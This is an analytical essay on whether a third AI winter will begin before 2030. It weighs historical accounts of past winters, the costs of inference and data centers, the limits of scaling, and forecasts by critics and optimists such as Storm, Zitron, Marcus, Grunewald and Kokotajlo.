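# Will there be another AI winter before 2030? The arguments from the cost of automation and the limits of scaling

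## What an AI winter is and what the forecast claims

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall across the whole field and stay low. Most histories count two. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980, after harsh official reviews of AI research in Britain and the United States. The second ran from about 1987 to 1993, after the market began to collapse for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hand-written rules. Some people now forecast a third before 2030. They argue that automating work with AI costs more than it returns and that the gains from making models larger keep shrinking. The sell-off in AI shares from October to December 2026 has made the question topical.

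Historians disagree about how many AI winters there have been and when they happened. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, cites the conventional dates in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), but thinks the winter of the 1970s never happened, since the research community grew throughout it. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in the same magazine, he describes the later winter as a slump of two decades, much longer than the conventional dates suggest. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, gathered sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs and found that they tend to show a winter from 1995 to 2010, which begins after the usual second winter ends. They rescaled each chart to run from −10 to +10, so the comparison can show when people think winters happened but not much about how severe they were. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises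 & Empty Threats*, cautions that AI insiders wrote most accounts of AI winters, usually from an American point of view.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen define a winter by reduced funding, interest and progress. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists disappointment, lost confidence and reduced funding, but not reduced progress. Her definition is more useful. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen themselves describe a boom between 2000 and 2010 in research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by reasoning programs. That boom came in the middle of a period the charts show as a winter. If good work can continue while funding is low, the rate of progress should be measured separately.

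### Where the term comes from

The phrase "AI winter" first reached a large audience in 1984, at a panel of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. AI was booming, but Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the panel, spoke of "deep unease" among researchers old enough to remember leaner years. He described a worst case for five years ahead. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a large Pentagon programme, would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work, and Japan would abandon its Fifth Generation computer project. Every start-up would fail, big companies would lose interest, nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people, he said, already called this condition the "AI Winter",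 after nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely.

Umbrello (2021), in *AI Winter*, credits the phrase to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two leading AI researchers. He also repeats the Canadian AI researcher Daniel Crevier's description of a winter as a chain reaction: cynicism spreads from researchers to the mass media and then to funding bodies, and serious research stops. This sequence does not appear in the transcript of the 1984 panel, although people often attribute it to that panel. Minsky was not a panelist, and Schank, who was, told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant".

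Schank worried about the AI groups that companies such as Xerox, Texas Instruments and Exxon were setting up, often staffed by people who had learned the subject from a book. He feared that these groups would produce less than their employers expected. The companies' presidents would then complain to people near the top of the Defense Department that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing for it, and government funding for research would suffer. His scenario is closer to the present forecast than Crevier's dominoes are, because it starts with paying customers who do not get what they paid for.

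John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built one of the few commercially successful expert systems, doubted the whole mechanism. He said people might be too optimistic about what the systems could do, how quickly a novice could learn to build them, how many projects would succeed, and how few mistakes the finished systems would make. But he could not see why any of these disappointments would make customers abandon the technology rather than become better informed about it. An audience member objected that companies with a lot of money in AI had high hopes for it, and that researchers worried about their funding should not dismiss this.

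Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade, the collapse was happening much as Drew McDermott had outlined. But John McDermott's question still needs an answer. Anyone who predicts a winter has to explain how disappointment leads to the withdrawal of money.

Haigh pointed out in an interview with TWiT, a technology podcast network, that nobody on the panel spoke of a previous winter. He argued that insiders, especially from MIT, began to describe the late 1970s as a slump only in the 1990s. The panel's transcript confirms that nobody mentioned an earlier "winter", but it does not fully support his broader argument, because one questioner recalled a severe cut in the Pentagon's funding for speech research in the late 1970s. Ron Ohlander, of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, replied that most of the AI programme had survived.

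### Some terms from the economics of AI

This forecast concerns AI models, which are very large collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. *Inference* is running the trained model to get answers. Both use *compute*, the amount of calculation involved. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. If a product's price doesn't cover the cost of inference, the company loses more money as use grows.

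*Scaling* means improving models by using more compute, more data and larger models. It has *diminishing returns* if each further unit of input brings a smaller gain than the last. Suppose the first $1 billion brings a model's error rate on some task down to 10%, the next $1 billion to 8%, and the one after that to 7%. The model is still improving, but whether the last percentage point is worth $1 billion to an investor depends on the task. An error rate of 7% may be no more useful than 8% to a firm that has to check every answer, while a fall from 1% to 0.1% might let it stop checking.

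The *cost of automation* is the total a firm spends to have AI do a task: running the model, connecting it to the firm's other systems, reviewing its work and fixing its mistakes. If most of this total is reviewers' wages, it may hardly change even when the price of inference falls steeply.

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on lasting assets, which in AI means mainly data centers and the chips inside them. The company pays at the start, and any earnings arrive over years. If it pays $10 billion for chips and expects them to last five years, it will typically record a cost of $2 billion a year, so its reported profit can look healthy long before anyone knows whether the chips will earn back their price. *Run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, though it may have taken in only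 $7 billion over the past twelve months. Run rate is a fair guide to the coming year's revenue unless customers are only trying the product out.

### The forecast as a chain of claims

Put in full, the forecast consists of four claims and a deadline:

1. Scaling yields less. Each further round of compute, data and model size buys a smaller improvement.
2. Automation disappoints on cost. Firms find that having AI do the work, with everything this involves, costs more than it returns.
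3. Investors and customers withdraw.
4. Funding for AI research falls across the field, and stays down for years.

All of this has to happen by the end of 2029.

The claims support one another, but each can fail while the others hold. Automation could stay profitable even if scaling brought smaller improvements, because firms would keep finding uses for the models they already have, and those models would probably get cheaper to run. John McDermott expected something like this of expert systems. He thought people would get less than their wildest dreams but more than they had before, and would be content. Models could also keep improving at full speed but cost too much to supervise, which would give customers a reason to leave.

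Disappointed customers do not always leave. Ohlander told the 1984 panel that at the Naval Electronic Systems Command he had looked at practically every project that involved computers, and every one had run into trouble, with overruns, late deliveries and many outright failures. The government kept buying because a few key successes made the rest worth putting up with. He was too optimistic in predicting that the same would hold for AI, but the Navy did buy computers this way, and large companies buy software in much the same way today.

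Investors could pull out and still leave research with enough money. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested to the panel that AI might get a "dusk" instead of a winter, with a smaller and less fragile bubble. His example was biotechnology, where people had made incredible claims a few years earlier and many companies had since gone back to solid research. During the real winter, work on neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Mitchell recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

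Then there is the deadline. A forecaster could be right about everything else and see the money leave in 2033.

A chain like this is less probable than it feels, because the probabilities multiply. If someone gives each of the four claims a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have come true, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. At 90% each, it is still only about 66%. These figures are illustrations, not anyone's estimates. The product is a lower bound on the chance of a winter, because a war, a deep recession or restrictive laws could also cut off funding while scaling and automation were both doing well. A winter for any reason should therefore always get a higher probability than a winter for these particular reasons.

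### Crash, slowdown and winter

People who argue about the forecast often misunderstand each other because they confuse three events. A *market crash* is a steep fall in the prices of AI-related shares and bonds. A *slowdown* is a drop in the rate at which AI systems improve. A *winter* is the lasting, field-wide fall in funding and interest defined above. A crash or a slowdown could help cause a winter. But a crash mostly hurts companies that need to raise new money, and it doesn't reduce the cash that a profitable company already has. A slowdown might even lead companies to spend more on research for a while, if they think a new method would speed up progress again.

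A change of mood is an even weaker sign of a winter. In the autumn of 2025, Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, reported that corporate projects were stuck at the pilot stage, buyers were questioning their returns, and small and midsize start-ups faced closer scrutiny. She called this a cold snap. The article also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI would reach nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 and pass $2 trillion in 2026. Confidence was falling, but spending was still expected to grow, and a winter requires both to fall.

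In 2023, Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, proposed counting a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI as an AI winter. He later said this test was broader than the word "winter" implies, and perhaps too broad, since he could imagine such a fall that did not look like a winter. He had chosen a broad test on purpose, because he was arguing that a winter was unlikely and wanted to give the other side the benefit of the doubt.

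An invented example shows how far the tests can come apart over a single year.

| Measure | 2027 | 2028 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of AI share prices | 100 | 50 | Down 50%: a market crash |
| Global investment in AI | $1,000 billion | $600 billion | Down 40%: Grunewald's test not met |
| Yearly gain of the best models on a capability index | 15 points | 15 points | No change: no slowdown |

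On these figures, 2028 would not be an AI winter, though newspapers would probably call it one. If investment fell to $450 billion instead, the 55% drop would meet Grunewald's threshold. But if it then recovered to $900 billion in 2029, there would still have been no winter, only one terrible year. Grunewald noted a similar drop from 2014 to 2015, when corporate investment in AI apparently fell by 49%, just short of his threshold. People now remember that period as part of the boom.

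A slow decline creates the opposite problem. If investment falls by 25% a year for three years, $1,000 billion becomes about $422 billion. That 58% fall is a good candidate for a winter, though no single year comes near 50%. It therefore makes sense to measure the fall from the peak to the low point, and also how long the low lasts. The choice of series matters too, because Gartner's total includes AI in smartphones and personal computers and could hold steady even if funding for start-ups and laboratories collapsed.

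A fall in investment has to last to count as a winter. If investment halves in the middle of 2029, nobody will be able to tell by the end of that year whether a winter has begun or the fall is temporary, like the one in 2015 but larger. A bet on the forecast would need to require that the fall start before 2030, but be settled a couple of years later.

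## The case that a new winter will come before 2030

Many people who expect the AI boom to end badly predict a market crash or the failure of particular companies rather than a winter, and some expect other kinds of AI to do well afterwards. But their arguments overlap with those of people who do predict a winter, and anyone defending that forecast will need most of these arguments.

### Unreliable systems

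William Eden predicted a winter in a Twitter thread in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that AI systems were too unreliable and inscrutable for most valuable work, that hardware limits would keep them from getting much better, and that products built on them would not be very profitable. He thought AI looked like a classic bubble.

Eden concluded that little of the economy's value lies in work where it is enough for answers to be correct 99% of the time. Getting from 99% to 99.99% is much harder than getting to 99%. For example, people had been predicting for over a decade that self-driving cars would arrive soon. Long tasks make the problem worse. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, it will almost never do so. But this assumes that nothing catches mistakes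 along the way. A programmer's AI assistant can run tests on its code and try again, so it can do much better than its error rate per step suggests. Eden's objection is strongest where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it.

Eden's thread leaves open the possibility that reliability will slowly improve. In *The Coming AI Winter*, a January 2026 guest essay on the blog Balloon Juice, Graziani argues that it can't improve enough. On his account, every AI system estimates the statistical distribution that its data came from, learns a rule for making good decisions under that distribution, and applies the rule to new cases. He argues that reasoning involves sudden insight, which a continuous learning process cannot reproduce. He concludes that current methods will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with the full range of human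 abilities. In his view, the $3 trillion to $5 trillion that the industry plans to invest by 2030 is therefore aimed at something that doesn't exist. He also thinks that hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce, will never go away.

Graziani's description of learning is fair in outline, but his conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow from it. Gradual training can produce a program that works in discrete steps, and whether those steps amount to reasoning depends on what they are. His claim about hallucinations is more relevant to the forecast, but an error rate that never reaches zero would cause a winter only if errors stayed frequent enough, in enough kinds of work, that customers stopped paying. The absence of AGI would drive away only the investors who are paying for it, and some are probably paying for coding tools.

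### Storm's four bottlenecks

Eden's doubts about profit came partly from the cost of inference. Analysts had told him that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, which is ruinous in a business where a 10% improvement is a big deal. That gap has probably long since closed. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, reports that the price of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from about $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025.

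But Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks the total cost of inference has risen anyway, because newer models produce many more tokens as they work through a problem. By his figures, a typical business query used fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 and about 22,000 in 2025. At $20 per million tokens, 220 tokens cost 0.44 cents, and at $0.40 per million, 22,000 cost 0.88 cents. So the query became twice as expensive even though the price per token fell fiftyfold. Storm doubts that customers will pay double for a much better answer, though they might.

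Storm argues that better chips don't solve this. He calculates the industry's compute by multiplying the efficiency of each chip by the number of chips. If the need for compute quadruples while chips become twice as efficient, companies need twice as many chips. He cites the consulting firm Bain, which found that the need for compute has been growing more than twice as fast as chip efficiency.

The first of the four bottlenecks in Storm's paper is that revenue will not cover costs. Companies plan to spend more than $5 trillion on data centers between 2026 and 2030. According to JPMorgan, the industry would need $650 billion in revenue every year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on that spending. Bain estimates that AI companies will need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and will probably fall $800 billion short. Storm expects cheap Chinese models to push prices down in the meantime.

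Some of Storm's arithmetic is wrong, and the mistakes make the industry look worse. He says that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, and puts this at about 4 million people, when it is 40 million. At $20 a month, they would bring in $9.6 billion a year, more than three times what he thinks OpenAI receives from all its paying ChatGPT users, including companies. He also claims that a hundredfold increase in tokens requires two hundred times as much calculation, because each token needs two operations for every number in the model. But each token already needed those two operations, so the calculation also increases a hundredfold. Correcting these errors narrows the gap between revenue and spending but comes nowhere near closing it.

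The second bottleneck is debt. Companies will have to borrow to pay for the data centers because revenue won't cover the cost. Storm thinks the chips they buy may be obsolete in two or three years, which would leave lenders with claims on equipment that no longer earns much.

The third constraint is construction. A very large data center now takes about two years to build, and Storm expects this to rise to seven years or more as suppliers run short of workers, materials and grid connections. Mitsubishi already tells customers that gas turbines ordered now will not arrive until 2030. Turbine makers are reluctant to build new factories because these take decades to pay off and the boom might end much sooner.

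This partly undermines the argument about revenue. Storm predicts a glut of AI services and a price war, but if companies can't build the data centers, there may be no glut, and those that already have capacity could charge more for it. A shortage of turbines might also prevent the worst of the investments he warns about.

Finally, Storm argues that scaling has begun to show diminishing returns, because language models match patterns and lack a sound model of the world. If he is right, companies are spending more and more on models that will never be trustworthy enough for high-stakes work.

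Even if all four bottlenecks are real, Storm's prediction is limited to a crash in data-center investment. He expects it "rather sooner than later" but doesn't give a year. He expects specialised AI tools, such as those for protein science, drug research and code generation, to pay off because they don't need such enormous investments. But some of the leading coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, run on the large general models he expects to fail, so if coding is a good business, part of the spending he calls wasted is funding it.

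### The companies' finances

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, bases his case on what AI companies have promised to pay. He argues in *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He cites an estimate that companies have planned data centers totaling 190 gigawatts of capacity, and a statement by Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. Zitron puts the total at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but multiplying those figures gives $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. He estimates that lenders supply barely $250 billion a year in data-center debt and would have to supply two to four times as much.

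If demand disappoints, however, companies can cancel the data centers they haven't started, and they will then need much less revenue. Signed contracts are harder to escape. Zitron counts about $375 billion in commitments by Anthropic for compute and chips, and says the company must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for them. This is the better part of his case because it involves a specific company, sum and date. He has a good argument for a crash either way, because Nvidia loses orders if companies cancel their plans, and the companies may not be able to pay if they go ahead.

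Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has been making a similar argument for longer. In August 2023, he noted in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* that investors were valuing companies as if generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would become a trillion-dollar market, but revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. He wrote that revenue might grow a thousandfold, but that this growth might never happen.

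In his next article he explained why profits would be hard to make. The companies were all using similar techniques and training on similar data, so none would keep a technical lead for long and they would have to compete on price. Training and inference would remain expensive, and unreliable products would limit what customers were willing to pay.

On 13 November 2026, with AI shares falling, Marcus (2026) claimed in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that events had proved him right. He said that prices were lower, competition was fiercer, and profits were still elusive. One family of Anthropic's models had reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. He conceded that Anthropic had made a profit in a single quarter, but attributed it to subsidies from Elon Musk and a temporary frenzy of use.

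The 2023 warning was wrong about revenue. Storm, a critic of the industry, puts OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at roughly $13 billion, at least ten times what Marcus had heard for all of generative AI two years earlier. Marcus's claim about profits has held up better. But a price war would benefit buyers even if it ruined the companies selling AI. If several companies offer equally good models at low prices, other firms will find more uses for them, and researchers will be able to do more with the same grant. So the lack of a lasting technical lead is a reason to expect AI companies to lose value, but only a weak reason to expect interest in AI to collapse.

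Marcus has also complicated his own argument about reliability. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he told an interviewer in November that AI companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023, while letting the public believe that they were only making the models bigger. He had recommended a broadly similar hybrid in 2022. If the companies have taken his advice, their products should be getting more reliable, and his complaint is mostly about how the companies describe those products. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code is infrastructure around a simple loop that calls the model. This confirms that the conventional part is large, but a count of lines doesn't show whether that part or the model does the difficult work.

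Like Storm, Marcus does not forecast a winter for the whole field. He says a bubble in generative AI is popping, but he has written that different approaches, perhaps hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules, might prove vastly more valuable, and that AI could someday be a trillion-dollar annual market. In a CNBC interview described in Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, he said OpenAI might have to sell itself at a discount to a company such as Microsoft, which would hurt Nvidia. He thought the neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, were the most vulnerable because they depend on loans that are becoming more expensive.

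### Overconfidence and the pattern of past winters

Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that AI researchers keep making overconfident predictions because they understand intelligence poorly. This is a reason to expect another disappointment whatever the state of AI companies' finances. She says researchers treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, though the next steps may be of a completely different kind. They assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, though a computer can beat a chess champion more easily than it can match a small child's grasp of the physical world. They describe what programs do with words such as "reading" and "understanding", and then believe that the programs really read and understand. Drew McDermott, who was on the 1984 panel, had called such terms "wishful mnemonics" in the 1970s. Researchers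 also assume that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body.

Mitchell's four mistakes are a good explanation of why researchers promise too much, but they are little help in predicting when funders will stop believing them. Researchers were overconfident in good years as well as bad ones, and the mistakes would have been just as common in 2016, when no winter followed, as in 1986.

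Many people find the historical pattern more persuasive than any of these arguments, because winter followed both of the previous great AI booms. A forecaster who knew nothing else could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of booms that ended in a winter and divides by the number of booms plus two. That gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or a 75% chance that the present boom will also end in a winter, whether before 2030 or later. If Haigh is right that there was no winter in the 1970s, that chance is only 50%.

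The timing can be estimated by assuming that winters begin at random, at a constant rate in years when there isn't one already. The chance that at least one begins in the next three years is then 1 − e^(−3w/y), where *w* is the number of past winters and *y* is the number of non-winter years since 1956, when AI got its name. The third row of the table follows *Is another 'AI winter' coming?*, which describes a new winter as at least the fourth. The extra past winter in that row is assumed to have lasted about three years.

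| Way of counting | Winters | Years outside them | Chance that one begins in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haigh: one slump of about two decades | 1 | 50 | 6% |
| Conventional dates | 2 | 58 | 10% |
| Three past winters | 3 | 55 | 15% |
| Conventional dates, ignoring the years since 1993 | 2 | 25 | 21% |

The last row favors the forecast by leaving out the longest stretch without a winter, and the result is still about one in five. A defender can fairly reply that 2026 is an unusual year, because companies have never spent so much on AI and the shares are already falling. The forecast then depends on the evidence about the present boom, and the two earlier winters add little.

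### Earlier forecasts of a winter

In May 2018, the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a widely read blog post called *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*. He wrote that an AI winter, like a stock-market crash, is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to time. No winter came in the next few years, during which OpenAI released GPT-3 and then ChatGPT.

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In it he predicted something closer to a slowdown than a winter. In Fortune (2025), he recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Meta had mocked him for the article, and wrote that the first signs of pure scaling hitting a wall came in November 2024. By his own dating, he was more than two and a half years early.

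Marcus was also quick to look for confirmation of his 2023 forecast. Eleven days after making it, he conceded in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?* that it might be too soon to declare victory, but cited a survey in which only 28% of respondents had an AI project running across the whole enterprise. Low adoption nine months after a product appears is weak evidence that adoption will stay low.

In the spring of 2024, Zitron predicted that the boom would last about three more quarters, until around the beginning of 2025. Instead, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon reported that they would spend roughly $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and substantially more in 2026. In April 2024, *Pivot to AI* (2024) ridiculed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Meta would soon release models capable of "reasoning". OpenAI released its first model of this kind that September, though people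 still argue about whether the word is justified.

Talk of an AI winter returned in the autumn of 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) traces it to an MIT study claiming that 95% of organizations saw no measurable return on AI, and to disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5. The Bank of England warned about a bubble soon afterwards. By June 2026, according to Zitron, Anthropic alone had raised $95 billion in that year's funding rounds.

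The next forecast could still be right despite these failures, since someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. But its defenders should worry that earlier forecasters used much the same premises as today's: unreliable systems, exhausted methods and missing profits. If those premises were true in 2023, investment grew rapidly for three years despite them. Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He always thought the economics made no sense, but the timing depended on when investors would notice, which he couldn't predict. He connects the recent fall in share prices to the upheaval at Nvidia and the Democrats' gains in the November elections, neither of which has much to do with whether language models are reliable.

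### What the date requires

Almost any of these views is consistent with believing that AI investors will be disappointed some day, but predicting that a winter will begin before 2030 requires several further premises.

1. The bills must come due in time. Storm's estimate of how long chips last matters most here. If chips bought in 2026 are obsolete in three years, they have to earn back their cost by 2029. If they last six years, the reckoning could wait until 2032. Anthropic's revenue target for 2029 also falls just inside the deadline. But JPMorgan, in the report that Storm cites, thought that the big cloud companies' cash and the market for high-grade bonds could probably cover all of 2026's funding needs of about $700 billion. It expected those needs to outgrow the markets in 2030, when they pass $1.4 trillion.

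2. Revenue must not catch up first. A defender has to believe that better models, cheaper inference and new uses will together do too little over the next three years. It isn't enough that AI companies are losing money now.

3. Investors must lose patience in time, and stay impatient. The sell-off in the autumn of 2026 makes this easier to believe than it was a year ago. But a recovery in 2027 would use up a good part of the time left.

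4. Funders who don't need the markets must leave too. These include Microsoft and Alphabet, which have profits from other businesses, and governments, which have taxes.

5. The money must not simply move to other kinds of AI. Storm expects specialised tools to pay off, and Marcus hopes that something better will replace generative AI. If investors come to agree with them, funding could fall steeply for language models and recover elsewhere within a year or two.

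Eden, Zitron and Graziani give reasons to accept some of the first three premises. They give the least support for the last two, and without those premises the argument supports forecasting a crash but not a winter.

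## The case that no winter will come, and the view that it depends on progress

In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald (2023) replied at length to the doubts about hardware, reliability and profit in Eden's thread. On 27 March 2023 he put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. At the rate winters began in the past, using the conventional dates, the chance over those nearly seven years would have been about 22%. Grunewald thought AI had changed since the 1980s because it now worked. In his view, the earlier winters came mainly from a failure to produce impressive results, and good results would have attracted money even in a recession.

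### Grunewald's reply to Eden

Eden had argued that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, was running out, and that the world's compute would probably grow at most another 100-fold. Grunewald replied that chipmakers had other ways to improve performance, such as stacking circuits and connecting chips better. He also thought people should look at how much compute a company can afford for one model rather than at the chip, because that depends on the company's budget too.

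Grunewald has been right about this so far. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's use of compute, estimates that the data-center campuses companies were already discussing for 2030 could support training runs 500 to 15,000 times larger than GPT-4's. If anything, he was too cautious about budgets. He assumed that spending on a single training run would stop growing at $10 billion, and one family of Anthropic's models has reportedly already cost that much to develop.

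Grunewald partly agreed with Eden about reliability. He noted that the most impressive tasks an AI system can do at any given time are usually ones it often gets wrong. These get most of the attention, and people stop noticing abilities once they work. His example was sorting lists of ten single-digit numbers, which GPT-3 had failed to do in all 50 attempts two years earlier. ChatGPT succeeded in all five of Grunewald's attempts. Five is a very small sample, and a different prompt had already raised GPT-3's score a little, so the wording may explain some of the improvement.

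The same thing has since happened with much harder problems. The best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was 18.8% in December 2025, according to Manifold, a play-money forecasting site. By September 2026 it was 97.6% on a corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But people can often check a mathematical answer with little effort, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary office work, which takes a lot of effort to check.

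Self-driving cars were Eden's best example, so Grunewald used them as a test case. Driving combines many different tasks, failure at any of them can kill somebody, and the hardest situations take the longest to master, so the cars seem almost ready for years. Even so, he saw no self-driving winter. Funding passed $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade, although public enthusiasm had faded. He admitted that his data weren't great, and 2021 was a boom year for start-ups of all kinds, so choosing it favors his argument. Later events support him better, since Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. An industry can evidently miss its deadlines by many years and still raise money. He added that most uses of language models are less dangerous than driving, so customers will tolerate more mistakes.

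Grunewald's predictions about profit have had mixed results. He expected models like GPT-3.5 to become as cheap to run as a web search within three to six years. Judging by the fall in token prices that Storm reports, it probably took less than three. He also thought ChatGPT and many similar products would become profitable within one or two years, if they weren't already. He cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run. With an assumed 13 million users, that came to about $1.60 per user a month, while a subscription cost $20. His calculation left out the cost of training the next model. More than three years later, Marcus still called profits elusive.

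Grunewald thought that if a winter came, it would be because scaling stopped working, models never learned to cope with situations unlike their training data, or the data ran out. To illustrate the first, he imagined OpenAI training a GPT-5 with much more compute and getting an unimpressive model. The real GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, writes that its gains on benchmarks were marginal, though Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used, so GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling. Investors kept funding AI after the release, which is better evidence of how they respond to a disappointing model.

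### What investors are paying for

One of Grunewald's premises, that investors mostly want useful tools, probably no longer holds. He reasoned that if investors in 2023 had expected AGI within 10 or 20 years, they would have been putting in far more than a few hundred million dollars at a time. They now put in far more, so by his test, many of them have probably started to bet on AGI. Milmo (2026), in *‘We could hit a wall’*, quotes David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote that nothing less than AGI would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade.

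If Cahn is right, a stall would do more damage now than in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks, told Milmo in January 2026 that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He thought this could cause a financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions expect progress to continue at about its current pace. But he called a stall "a minority scenario" without giving a number, so he could have meant 5% or 40%. A winter caused by a stall must be less likely still, since a stall need not lead to one.

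The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees with Cahn. He told Milmo that generative AI would be a huge opportunity even without AGI, because it would change advertising, search, software and social networks. He did not find the spending outrageous compared with the roughly $600 billion a year that goes into extracting oil and gas. Landymore replies that modern society depends on oil and gas, and reasonably asks whether it could depend on chatbots nearly as much. JPMorgan also put the big cloud companies' funding needs for 2026 at about $700 billion, which is more than the oil and gas figure. But even if Evans is wrong that the current spending is sensible, he could still be right that a large business would survive a cut.

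### Customers who stay

The best general argument against a winter is that AI systems people already find useful will stay useful even if progress stops. A programmer who saves five hours a week with a coding assistant has no reason to cancel it if next year's version is no better.

The number of users could even keep growing for years. In a debate on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described four stages by which a technology affects society. Researchers improve its capabilities, companies turn these into products, people learn to use the products in their work, and finally business models, laws and norms adapt. He thinks the last stage is the slowest. If he is right, then even if capabilities stopped improving in 2027, much work would remain in the other three stages, all of it using existing models.

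However, the argument is much stronger for revenue than for investment. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of data centers, which last five years, and demand doubles. It has to build another $100 billion of capacity and replace $20 billion that wears out, so it spends $120 billion. If demand then stays level, it only has to replace a fifth of its $200 billion of data centers, so it spends $40 billion. Its investment has fallen by 67% even though it has lost no customers. Even if demand grew by 20% that year, investment would fall by a third.

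A fall like that across the industry would meet Grunewald's test for a winter even if people kept using AI. Titotal, a commenter on Grunewald's post, put the chance of a 50% fall in investment above 30%, but doubted that people would think it fair to call that a winter, because internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash. Titotal thought an "AI autumn" was more likely, with steady investment, many users, and far fewer advances. Grunewald agreed that this could happen. Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, expects an autumn at worst, though he believes AI shares are in a bubble.

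### Kokotajlo's conditional forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and begins to transform the economy in 2028. He also thinks that if nothing like this happens by the end of the decade, there will be "a bit of an AI winter". *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes his reasoning from a debate. The largest training run cost $3 million to $5 million in 2020, and that figure grew by about two and a half orders of magnitude over the next five years. The same growth again would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he says tech companies could not afford.

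Two and a half orders of magnitude is a factor of about 316, or growth of about 3.2 times a year over five years. The table starts from his higher figure for 2020. Starting from his lower figure would give $300 billion in 2030.

| Year | Cost of the largest training run, if the trend holds |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 million |
| 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| 2026 | $5 billion |
| 2027 | $16 billion |
| 2028 | $50 billion |
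| 2029 | $160 billion |
| 2030 | $500 billion |

Other estimates are in the same range. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. An earlier Epoch projection, which Fortune (2024) published, gave a median estimate of $140 billion for the hardware cost. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch called that projection "a naive extrapolation". The difference between $140 billion and $500 billion is only about 13 months of growth at Kokotajlo's rate.

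What the $500 billion buys matters more. If it is the price of the hardware, the company can use the same machines for other work after the run. But if it covers only the use of the hardware during the run, the hardware itself might cost close to $5 trillion, because a six-month run takes up only a tenth of the life of chips that last five years. Kokotajlo would then be right that nobody could pay, and the trend would break sooner. Even the $160 billion run of 2029 might need $1.6 trillion of hardware.

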